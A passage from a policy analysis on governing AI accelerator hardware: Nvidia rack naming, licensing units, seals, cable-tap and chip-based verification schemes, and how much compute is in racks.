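Physical tracing cannot detect remote rental. If a Chinese company rents a rack in Malaysia over the internet, the rack is still at its declared address, its seal is intact and every GPU passes a location check. Identifying the renter requires the data centre's customer records.

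BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to US export regulations, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre could therefore rent out hardware that the customer would have needed a licence to import. BIS describes the November 2026 rule as a way to bring remote access into line with controls on physical shipments, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

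Hardware at the 12-million-TPP threshold can still do a fair amount of computing. At 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation, it would perform about 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days and reach the EU's 10²⁵ threshold in a little over six months. The TPP limit alone doesn't restrict how long a customer can run the hardware.

A customer could also rent from several companies. Three unrelated data centres that each provided 11 million TPP would apparently stay below the threshold, unless BIS treated them as linked. Each operator might not know about the other two. Detecting the total would require the operators to share customer records or report rentals to BIS, and would also require reliable information about who ultimately owns each customer.

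Even within one data centre, enforcing the threshold means knowing how many GPUs each customer can use. That information is in the operator's own scheduling and partition records, so an inspector who counted every rack correctly would still have to rely on the operator to say who was using them.

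## What happens to the unit when the fast interconnect spans several racks?

In most racks on sale today, the cabinet and the scale-up domain contain the same 72 accelerators. A seal around the cabinet therefore encloses the whole fast network, and a licence for one covers the other. Nvidia's two-cabinet NVL36x2 is a small exception. Nvidia plans a much larger one, NVL576, in which eight cabinets would share a single NVLink domain. It had already used that name for a very different machine.

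### Two machines called NVL576

In March 2025, Nvidia announced the Rubin Ultra NVL576, a single liquid-cooled rack that would draw 600 kilowatts and go on sale in the second half of 2027, as Data Center Dynamics reported. The rack design, called Kyber, turns the compute trays on their sides, like books on a shelf, to fit more of them in. The rack would hold 144 GPU packages, each with four large pieces of silicon, or dies, and the 576 in the name is the total number of dies.

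Nvidia was now counting each die as a GPU. It had previously counted each Blackwell package in a GB200 rack as one GPU, although the package has two dies. Nvidia said that "Blackwell was named wrong", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027*. Jensen Huang apologised on stage for the change, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU*. The next rack, with 72 Rubin packages of two dies each, became the Vera Rubin NVL144.

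The new count lasted less than a year. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Offers a Preview of What's Next for Gigawatt-Scale AI Factories* still used the name NVL144 for the Vera Rubin rack in late 2025. By January 2026, StorageReview was calling it the NVL72, because Nvidia had gone back to counting packages. In March 2026, Nvidia used the package count for its whole range, which gave the old names new meanings:

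| Name | Meaning in 2025 | Meaning in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVL144 | One rack with 72 packages | One Kyber rack with 144 packages |
| NVL576 | One Kyber rack with 144 packages | Eight racks with 72 packages each |
| NVL1152 | A possible Kyber rack with 288 packages | Eight Kyber racks with 144 packages each |

The 2025 meaning of NVL1152 comes from *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025). SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published it, had heard of such a design from suppliers. Nvidia also sells a 40-rack group called the Vera Rubin POD with 1,152 GPUs, but these are in 16 separate NVL72 racks, so they don't form one NVLink domain.

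Even people who examined the hardware found it hard to count. Lockwood, who photographed the Kyber display models at Nvidia's 2025 and 2026 conferences, thought the newer one had lost half its GPU density. But SemiAnalysis counted 144 packages in each model, with two on each of 72 compute blades in the first and four on each of 36 blades in the second. Lockwood also couldn't tell whether the new rack would still draw 600 kilowatts or only 300.

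### A licence for "576 GPUs"

Suppose a regulator had issued a licence in 2025 for "one system with up to 576 GPUs". The table shows four machines that could fit that description. It uses Nvidia's announced figure of 100 petaFLOPS of 4-bit arithmetic for a four-die Rubin Ultra package, as reported in The Decoder's *GTC 2026*.

| Machine | Racks | Packages | Dies | Peak 4-bit operations per second |
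|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVL576 as announced in 2025 | 1 | 144 | 576 | 14 × 10¹⁸ |
| NVL576 as announced in 2026, four-die packages | 8 | 576 | 2,304 | 58 × 10¹⁸ |
| The same system with two-die packages | 8 | 576 | 1,152 | 29 × 10¹⁸ |
| Eight GB200 racks joined together | 8 | 576 | 1,152 | 5.8 × 10¹⁸ |

The two machines that Nvidia called NVL576 differ by a factor of four. The table includes a two-die row because Nvidia has reportedly cancelled the four-die Rubin Ultra and kept a version with about half the performance, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year*. So the computing power behind the name could change again even if the number of packages and racks stays the same.

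A licence could avoid most of this trouble with wording along these lines:

> This licence covers the accelerators and enclosures listed in the schedule, up to a total processing performance of X. An accelerator is one chip package, and the schedule states how many dies it contains. Accelerators belong to the same domain if the installed hardware can connect them at Y gigabytes per second or more in each direction, regardless of how many enclosures they occupy or how software divides them. Product names have no legal effect.

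Total processing performance (TPP), the measure in the US export rules, excludes sparsity and doesn't depend on how anyone counts GPUs. The words "in each direction" prevent confusion with Nvidia's figures, which usually add the two directions together. The phrase about installed hardware stops an owner from splitting a domain into partitions for an inspection and rejoining them afterwards.

The speed threshold, Y, is the weakest part. A threshold of 500 gigabytes a second would separate the GB200's NVLink connections, which run at 900, from its InfiniBand ports, which run at 50. But Vera Rubin's scale-out network already provides about 200 per GPU, and ordinary cluster networks could pass 500 after a few more years of growth. A manufacturer could also build links between racks that ran just below the threshold, as Nvidia once made chips with slower links for China. A regulator would have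 to revise Y regularly, but the limit on TPP would still work if Y were out of date.

### From copper to light

A scale-up domain is about the size of a rack mainly because copper wires carry very fast signals only a short distance. Nvidia packs the GPUs tightly so that copper can reach all of them, which saves the cost and power of converting the signals to light. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands*, say that domains beyond 144 GPUs need optical links because the Kyber rack is close to the greatest density copper can serve. Copper can connect a slightly larger domain if two cabinets stand side by side. Suppliers have explored joining two Kyber racks this way into a 288-GPU system, which would need up to 20,736 additional pairs of wires.

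The number of ports on each switch chip also limits the size of the domain. Each switch chip has one port for every GPU in a GB200 rack, 72 in total, and each of Kyber's 72 switch chips has 144 links, also one per GPU. A 576-GPU domain would exceed both, so Nvidia plans a second layer of switches. The first layer would connect the GPUs within each rack, and the second would connect the first-layer switches to each other. Data sent between racks would typically cross three switch chips instead of one.

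Nvidia's announcement doesn't say how many switches this would take, but the GB200's parts give a rough idea. Each GPU has 18 links, so 576 GPUs have 10,368. To keep full speed between any two GPUs, each first-layer chip would use 36 ports for GPUs and 36 for links to the second layer:

- First layer: 10,368 ÷ 36 = 288 chips
- Second layer: 10,368 ÷ 72 = 144 chips

The total of 432 switch chips is three times the number in eight separate racks. If all the links between the layers were optical, the system would also need 10,368 optical links, each with equipment at both ends to convert signals to and from light. Designers could save money by using fewer links between racks, but data would then move more slowly between racks than within them.

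Nvidia has built a working prototype called Polyphe from GB200 hardware. It uses pluggable optics, small modules that slot into a port and convert electrical signals to light. SemiAnalysis had earlier worked out a similar GB200 design and found that these modules made it far too expensive. Patel and colleagues expect the Rubin Ultra version to use co-packaged optics, which do the conversion right beside the switch chip, but they say Nvidia hasn't confirmed this. They also expected Nvidia to make the NVL576 only in small numbers, for testing.

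A second layer of switches would make the size of a domain much less fixed. The GB200 rack stops at 72 GPUs because its switches have no free ports. With two layers of the same 72-port chips, the theoretical maximum at full speed is 72² ÷ 2, or 2,592 GPUs, which is 36 racks. The 576-GPU limit would then be Nvidia's product choice, and an owner with enough switches might be able to exceed it. Nvidia's current control software allows at most 72 GPUs per domain, but that limit is easier to change than the number of ports on a chip.

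The rack could matter even less in the Feynman generation, which Nvidia plans after Rubin Ultra. Patel and colleagues report that Huang told financial analysts the NVL1152 would be "all CPO", meaning co-packaged optics throughout, but they still expect copper inside each rack. If Huang's description is right, a GPU would no longer need to be in the same cabinet as its switches, and 144 GPUs would share a rack only for convenience.

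### Plans and delays

The NVL576 is still a plan, and it may arrive late. On 6 July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had slipped by more than a year, to 2028, because it was hard to manufacture the midplane, the large circuit board that the compute trays and switches plug into. SemiAnalysis added that the NVL576 would probably also be late or limited to small volumes, according to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (2026).

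Nvidia planned a stopgap, the NVL72x2, that would have placed two 72-GPU racks back to back. SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia dropped it after large cloud companies objected to the awkward layout and the extra work of running it. According to The Decoder's account of the same report, the optical switch for joining many racks won't arrive until Feynman. That would leave Nvidia without a proven way to build domains larger than 72 GPUs from Rubin Ultra chips.

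Nvidia denied the delay, according to *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact on Nvidia's long-term rack* (Tu, 2026). It said publicly, "Our roadmap is intact", but *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) notes that it wasn't clear which roadmap Nvidia meant. Nine days after the delay was reported, Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin hardware without addressing Kyber, according to *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026).

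*Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs* (Dotson, 2026) reports that in October Nvidia gave key Vera Rubin rack and compute-tray designs to the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. That should help more companies build the current type of rack, but it doesn't show when Kyber will arrive. Wccftech repeats a rumour that AMD's MI500, the generation after the chips in Helios, will launch around the second half of 2027. The rumour describes the chip but not the size of its scale-up domain.

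If SemiAnalysis is right, Nvidia's cabinets and domains will mostly match until about 2028. That leaves little time for a governance scheme, since CNAS estimates that physically securing the chips would alone take 18 months to four years. A regulator who started designing a scheme around the 72-GPU rack today could finish just as Nvidia's domains outgrew the cabinet.

Google already runs much larger domains. Its TPU v4 pod, which the company described in 2023, has 4,096 of Google's own AI chips in 64 racks. Copper connects the 64 chips in each rack, and optical fibres connect the racks. Unlike NVLink, which connects every chip to all the others through switches, the pod's network links each chip directly to six neighbours. Google's later Ironwood pods have up to 9,216 chips.

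The fibres in a TPU v4 pod lead to optical switches with tiny mirrors that redirect light from one fibre to another. Software can move the mirrors to combine racks into machines of different sizes or to replace a failed rack with a working one. An inspector who examined the cables would learn which racks could be joined, but not which ones had previously worked together.

### When a domain is larger than a cabinet

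When eight sealed racks are joined into one 576-GPU domain, each seal protects the hardware in its own cabinet, but the fibres between the cabinets are outside all eight seals. Traffic on those fibres would need encryption, even if the seals made encryption unnecessary inside each rack, because someone could otherwise read or alter it.

Locked conduits around the fibres would help, but the owner would still control the room containing them. The alternative is to seal the whole row of eight racks as one enclosure. If 1% of GPUs needed service each year, the chance of having to open that enclosure within a year would be 99.7%, compared with 52% for a single rack.

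No factory would necessarily assemble the whole machine, either. Nvidia says its narrow racks are easier to ship, so the eight racks would presumably arrive separately, and technicians would connect them in the data centre. The company that built each rack could sign a manifest of its devices, but someone on site, such as the supplier's technicians or an inspector, would have to record which racks were connected. If the owner did it, the regulated party would be vouching for the size of its own machine.

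Checking the connections would also take more work. In the full-speed design above, a verifier would have to confirm 20,736 links, half of them between switches, compared with 10,368 for eight separate racks. Timing would be less useful for detecting a relay device, because a legitimate 50-metre fibre adds a quarter of a microsecond in each direction, about as much as a secret detour into the next room. The verifier would need to know the length of each fibre to tell the two apart.

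Owners could also regroup the racks by changing the cables between them. Sixteen suitable racks could form two domains of 576 GPUs, four of 288 or sixteen of 72. An owner could show an inspector sixteen separate machines and reconnect the fibres later that day without breaking a seal. Owners will sometimes have good reasons to change the layout, so banning all re-cabling would be unpopular and probably unnecessary. A more practical rule would require a record of each change, signed by the switches at both ends of the new links.

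The inspector would have one advantage, because a standard GB200 rack can't join a larger NVLink domain until someone replaces its switch trays. A regulator could therefore treat switch trays with optical NVLink ports as controlled equipment and keep a closer watch on racks that contain them.

Faults would also spread further. Suppose one of the eight racks fails a check and loses its licence. If the switches disconnect it, 504 GPUs remain, but a model spread evenly across the domain would lose an eighth of its data and stop working. The operator would have to reload the model on the remaining GPUs, if it fitted. If the failed rack also contained second-layer switches, the other seven could lose some or all of their connections to each other.

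Such interruptions could be common even if everyone followed the rules. If each sealed rack had one false alarm every ten years, a domain of eight would have one about every 15 months. A grace period of a few days would limit the damage by giving the operator time to move its work off the affected rack.

### Licensing the enclosure, the domain or the performance

A regulator responsible for 100,000 GPUs could license each enclosure, each domain or each unit of performance. The table uses 10 million TPP, roughly one Vera Rubin rack, as the unit of performance.

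| One licence for each | Separate 72-GPU racks | The same racks joined in groups of eight | 144-GPU racks joined in groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosure | 1,389 | 1,389 | 695 |
| Domain | 1,389 | 174 | 87 |
| 10 million TPP | 400 with GB200 GPUs, 1,400 with Vera Rubin | Unchanged | Depends on the GPUs |

Licensing by domain would greatly reduce the number of licences, but that number would depend on the cabling. An owner could go from 1,389 licences to 174 without buying or selling a GPU. A fee per licence would give owners a reason to connect racks unnecessarily. If large domains faced stricter rules, owners might instead declare small ones and join them later.

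False alarms would also affect more GPUs if each licence covered a whole domain. At one false alarm per rack every ten years, the 1,389 racks would have about 139 a year. If each alarm suspended one enclosure's licence, about 10,000 GPUs would be affected over the year, counting repeats. If each suspended the licence of a 576-GPU domain, about 80,000 would be affected.

An enclosure licence is easier to check because the enclosure has a physical boundary, a seal and a list of contents, and rearranging the fibres doesn't change any of them. But 1,389 separate licences would look the same whether the racks worked alone or in groups of eight. That may not matter if the aim is to prevent a company from training a large model, because the company can join racks over InfiniBand anyway, which a rule about NVLink domains wouldn't stop. The domain matters more if a regulator worries about what very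 large, tightly connected machines can do, such as quickly running a model too big for one rack.

A performance licence would treat equal amounts of computing equally and would still apply if a product were renamed. Of the three kinds of licence, only this one would have treated the two versions of NVL576 as different sizes for the right reason, which is that their performance differs. But TPP is only a calculated figure, and someone still has to find and count the GPUs.

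The most workable arrangement seems to be a licence for each enclosure, with a limit in TPP and a list of the other enclosures that the enclosure may join. The first-layer switches could enforce the list by refusing NVLink connections to any rack not on it. They suit this role because all NVLink traffic between racks would pass through them and their maker signs their firmware. To connect eight racks, the owner would request an amendment to all eight licences, but it would only need to report disconnecting one for repair.

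This would need features that no vendor has announced, including switches that check a neighbouring rack's identity against a signed list. It also would not restrict the scale-out network, so the owner of a rack removed from the list could keep training over InfiniBand at a lower speed.

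## Is the rack a better unit than the chip, the tray, the pod or the data centre?

A rule written for racks does not stop their owner from connecting them over InfiniBand, and it will fit less well if one fast network eventually spans eight cabinets. A smaller or larger unit would avoid some of these problems. The table compares five units, using the 100-megawatt site described earlier. A pod here means four racks with 288 accelerators in total, and the repair figures assume that 1% of GPUs need service each year.

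| | Chip | Tray | Rack | Pod | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number at the site | 40,000 | 10,000 | 556 | 139 | 1 |
| Identity today | A secret key | Keys in separate parts | An unsigned serial number | The owner's records | An address |
| Sealing | Needs a new, very tight enclosure | Needs a sealed drawer | Needs openings for air, coolant and cables | Guards are more practical | Guards and cameras |
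| Chance of a GPU repair inside within a year | 1% | 4% | 52% | 94% | Certain |
| Splitting and recombining | Can't be split, easy to combine | Can move to another rack | Trays can leave, racks can join | New cables change it | Hard to split, can work with other sites |
| What a monitor at the boundary can observe | One chip's data | Traffic through the network cards | Traffic to other racks | Prompts, answers and files | The same, plus people and power use |
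| Time to deploy | Months for firmware, years for hardware | Probably less than for new chips | Soon for a list of parts, unknown for proof of links | Weeks or months, as a design goal | Unknown; needs standards |

Keeping records by the rack makes sense because the rack is the smallest unit an inspector could easily count on foot and the largest whose contents a factory can normally list before delivery.

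The rack is an awkward size to seal, though, because it needs frequent repairs and posting a guard at each of 556 cabinets would be impractical. A chip seldom needs opening, and a data centre can do without a seal because guards can watch technicians come and go.

### Security inside the chip

The best argument for the chip is that its protection moves with it. Each accelerator keeps its own key and rules even if an owner pulls out a tray or re-cables a row of racks.

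IFP, an American think tank, proposes adding a guarantee processor and an anti-tamper enclosure to AI chips. It compares them to the odometer, which let people selling used cars prove how far the cars had been driven. A developer could prove how much computing went into a model, or that the model had passed a safety test, without handing over the model. IFP thinks a three-year programme costing about $30 million could take the technology far enough for industry to finish developing it.

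Petrie and Aarne give two security reasons for putting the guarantee processor on the main piece of silicon. Signals that never leave the chip are much harder to alter. And because the factory would make the chip and the processor together, nobody could divert chips before the processor was added.

Everyone would have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer. The millions of accelerators already in use could get new firmware but not the new hardware.

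Examining a single chip also reveals little about the whole job. Petrie and Aarne point out that an accelerator examined alone may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. It would look much the same whether it was one of eight working on a small model or one of 50,000 working on a very large one. A verifier would need to combine records from many chips to tell the difference.

### A guarantee processor in the tray

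Petrie and Aarne's quicker option is the replacement network card mentioned earlier, with a guarantee processor built in. Workload data passes through the card, which can also read an accelerator's memory directly, so a verifier would depend less on the accelerator's own reports. Designers could treat the accelerator as a black box, so they could more easily adapt the card to another company's chips.

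Another option is the control module, a plug-in board for managing a server. Operators can swap it without replacing the motherboard, but it isn't on the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

In a rack-scale system, NVLink traffic, which is much faster than the network card's, bypasses the card. The card would therefore monitor only the boundary of the rack, even though it sits inside a tray. That is still useful, because the card would handle the traffic that lets several racks train one model, and a rack seal does not affect that traffic. To monitor activity inside the rack, the card's processor would have to read GPU memory. In 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing blocked such reads by other companies' devices.

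A verifier would have to trust the card's maker and a seal around the card and the accelerators, since an owner could otherwise wire around the card. Retrofitting would be a big job because the site would need 40,000 cards at one per GPU, as in the GB200. The largest cloud companies also have their own cards and network software. Petrie and Aarne expect that replacing these would be possible but costly.

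### Monitoring the cables around a group of racks

Guarantee processors work only if both sides trust the chip that does the checking, and rival governments may never agree on one. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits. Even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), therefore treats the accelerators as untrusted and monitors the cables around them:

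1. Guards and inspectors make sure that a group of racks has no connection to the outside except through monitored cables.
2. A tap on each cable copies the traffic and computes hashes of it. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
3. A glass splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends, so the operator can check that no secrets leave with the hashes.
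4. The verifier later picks some hashes at random. The operator loads the matching data into isolated computers at the site, where each side's machines repeat the original work.
5. If the machines agree, they release a short verdict. A missing file counts as a failure, and a result that doesn't match leads to an investigation.

The number of record checks needed hardly depends on the size of the site, as with random checks of seals. If 3,000 random checks find no false records, the verifier can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the records are false.

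An earlier design from Oxford puts the taps at the data centre's connection to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) also allows for taps lower in the network. The MIRI paper suggests groups of a few hundred accelerators at sites that run finished models.

A single rack would usually be too small a group to monitor. The 72 InfiniBand ports on a GB200 rack can carry 28.8 terabits a second in each direction, 288 times the speed at which researchers have demonstrated a similar traffic-cleaning device. If the boundary encloses several racks, traffic between them stays inside, and the taps handle mainly prompts, answers and files. Training is harder to monitor because the group may have to include the whole training cluster. Otherwise, the taps must handle the much faster traffic between racks.

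Smaller groups have a security advantage, however. Rounding differences make it hard to reproduce a model's output exactly, and an operator could hide information in the discrepancies. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. A site with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. At the same rate per GPU, a pod of 288 would need more than four years. Exactly reproducible computing could reduce the leak to nearly zero, but a secret that fits in a few lines of text might still get out.

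Each side has to trust its own computers, and both have to trust the guards and some simple optical parts. The site would need taps, sensors and isolated checking computers, but the accelerators could stay as they are. Cankaya's goals are for the system to take weeks or months to deploy and to cost less than 10% of what the monitored hardware costs, ideally less than 1%, but the design still has to be built and tested. Nobody has yet made the fixed-circuit version of the device that removes hidden signals from the traffic.

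The taps also miss any computing whose results stay inside the group. As an optional remedy, Cankaya proposes filling the machines' memory with random data and timing how quickly they return samples. Local memory responds in about a tenth of a microsecond, while fetching from another machine takes one or two microseconds. A correct, fast answer would show that no hidden model remained in that memory. Cankaya expects one probe per NVLink domain to be affordable, but knows of no demonstration that network timing can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

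### A verifiable data centre

The largest practical unit is the whole site. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes extending attestation and confidential computing to all of a data centre's equipment. Outside parties could also access tamper-evident security cameras and verify the controls on who enters.

Using the data centre as the unit would make repairs much easier to handle. If a technician moved a tray from one rack to another, the site's total would stay the same and cameras would record the move. Operators would also have commercial reasons to pay for site-wide monitoring, because it could reassure customers and help AI companies prove that they meet security requirements. Confidential computing can verify which code is running, so a regulator could learn more from it about the work inside than from a seal or a camera.

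The verifier would have to trust the cameras, the entry records and the companies behind the attestation keys. Much of the retrofit would be cameras, locks and software. What remains hidden depends on which machines can attest and which code they disclose. A site-wide total is also coarse, since one missing tray would be 0.01% of the accelerators at the 40,000-GPU site. Finding where the tray had been would still require a list of each rack's contents.

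Aarne says that much of the technology exists in some form but that no standard defines how to combine it. Without one, a government can't require a "verifiable data centre", and two governments can't agree on what the term means.

### How much AI computing is in racks?

The choice of unit also determines how much hardware a regime covers. The research group Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, based on a chip's peak 8-bit speed relative to that of Nvidia's H100. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales at about 16 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2025 and 20 million by the end of December.

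These totals don't separate racks from servers, but sales by chip generation allow a rough estimate. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia had sold about 2.5 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, while Jensen Huang's figures imply three million. Each Blackwell GPU is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 8-bit precision.

| Hardware sold by autumn 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|
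| Blackwell, mostly in 72-GPU racks | 6.4–7.6 million | 40–47% |
| H100 and H200, mostly in eight-GPU servers | 4.0–4.3 million | 25–27% |
| Everything else, including Google's and Amazon's chips | 4.4–5.3 million | 28–33% |

Epoch AI calls the NVL72 the "overwhelmingly popular form factor for Blackwell" but gives no percentage. If at least 80% of Blackwell GPUs were in these racks, the racks provided between a third and just under half of the world's AI computing power.

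The share is probably higher now. I-Connect007's *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments* forecast that Blackwell and Rubin would make up more than 90% of Nvidia's high-end shipments in 2026. The world's total AI computing power has also been about tripling each year. If that continued through 2026, two-thirds of the total at the end of December would be less than a year old.

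A rule limited to Nvidia's and AMD's racks would still miss a lot of AI computing power. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's total at the end of 2025, led by its own TPU chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Google also puts TPUs in racks, but the fast network that connects them spans many racks. Petrie and Aarne write that one failed chip causes more trouble in a TPU grid than in an NVL72, where every GPU connects through central switches. Sealing spare chips inside the rack would therefore work less well for TPUs.

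A rule for Nvidia racks could leave out leading developers. At the end of 2025, it could have missed most of Anthropic's computing. The company was using an Amazon campus in Indiana with Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, out of a total that Epoch AI puts at one million or more, and it also rented Google's TPUs.

### Would buyers switch to smaller servers?

If the rules covered only racks, some buyers would probably switch to smaller servers. Nvidia sells Blackwell and Rubin GPUs in eight-GPU servers, and nine of these have as many GPUs as one rack. Epoch AI notes that Blackwell GPUs in the GB200 and GB300 systems have a speed rating only 10% higher than the same chips sold separately.

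Price would also give buyers little reason to stay with racks. Epoch AI cites estimates of $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU for a GB200 rack and $30,000 to $40,000 for a Blackwell GPU alone. If the rest of an eight-GPU server added 38% to the price of its GPUs, as in one estimate for the H100, the server would cost about $41,000 to $55,000 per GPU. With prices that close, a slow or expensive rack licence could easily lead buyers to choose eight-GPU servers instead.

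The main drawback of switching from racks to eight-GPU servers is that the fast network would connect eight GPUs instead of 72. Eight GB200-class GPUs have about 1.5 terabytes of memory, too little for a 1.8-trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, although a more compressed version would fit. Companies running the very largest models would therefore have good reason to stay with racks, but those running smaller models could switch fairly easily. Developers could still train across many servers over InfiniBand.

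Manufacturers would probably also offer products that fall just outside a rule defined by the rack, much as Nvidia designed chips for China around the export rules. A rule based on total processing performance would avoid this problem and let the owner choose between a sealed rack, sealed trays and a guarded room.

### Testing a layered design

The units can be combined. For example, each chip could prove its identity, a signed manifest and licence could tie the chips to a rack, and inspectors could visit the site. Whether this combination works depends on who is checking whom. Ansari also favours a layered approach, starting with domestic rules and adding more demanding technology for agreements between countries.

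**Domestic regulation.** Suppose a cloud company declares 500 racks at a site that has 556. An inspector could discover this by counting the racks, and the chips' signatures would show whether the company had listed the same GPUs at two sites. Inspectors could also concentrate on a few owners, since Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power.

Establishing who uses the racks is harder. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so a regulator would also need billing records and customer identity checks, which Ansari rates as available now or in the near term. Rack manifests would help verify those records. An expiring licence would add less, because a government can already order a domestic company to stop.

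Suppose a data centre in Malaysia legally receives 100 racks and its owner smuggles half of them to China in breach of export controls. The 3,600 diverted GPUs would fail a location check or stop responding, and the manifests would show which racks they came from. Their licences would then run out. If the owner refused an inspection, as Megaspeed refused some of Nvidia's inspections, the issuer could also decline to renew the licences of the remaining racks.

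All three layers help here, and the US government can regulate the company that holds the chips' keys. Ansari expects commercial evaders to rely mostly on software flaws, which current security techniques can address in principle. A well-funded smuggling network might also attack some chips physically, for example by disturbing their voltage during licence checks. The design would do little about a Chinese company that rented the racks where they stood, or about older GPUs whose owners never installed the licensing firmware.

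If the United States and China agreed to limit large training runs, neither would be likely to trust signatures from the other's chips or accept a licence that the other could withhold. Ansari thinks even a state would find it impractical to modify thousands of chips one at a time. The more serious danger is that a government adds a hidden flaw to an entire production run, because every chip would still pass attestation with a genuine key.

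The treaty would therefore have to rely mainly on inspectors, guards and monitored cables, with the chips' signatures as supporting evidence. Racks would still be useful for declarations, since each country could list its racks, let inspectors count them and assign each one to a monitored group. Ansari considers site inspections feasible now, but expects the chip-based tools for a treaty to take six to eight years or more to develop and deploy widely. Cable monitoring might partly substitute for those tools until then, if engineers can build it and it withstands serious attempts to defeat it.

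None of these layers would reveal a data centre that a government had kept off the list. Electricity use and infrared images can reveal a large hidden site, but Ansari notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.
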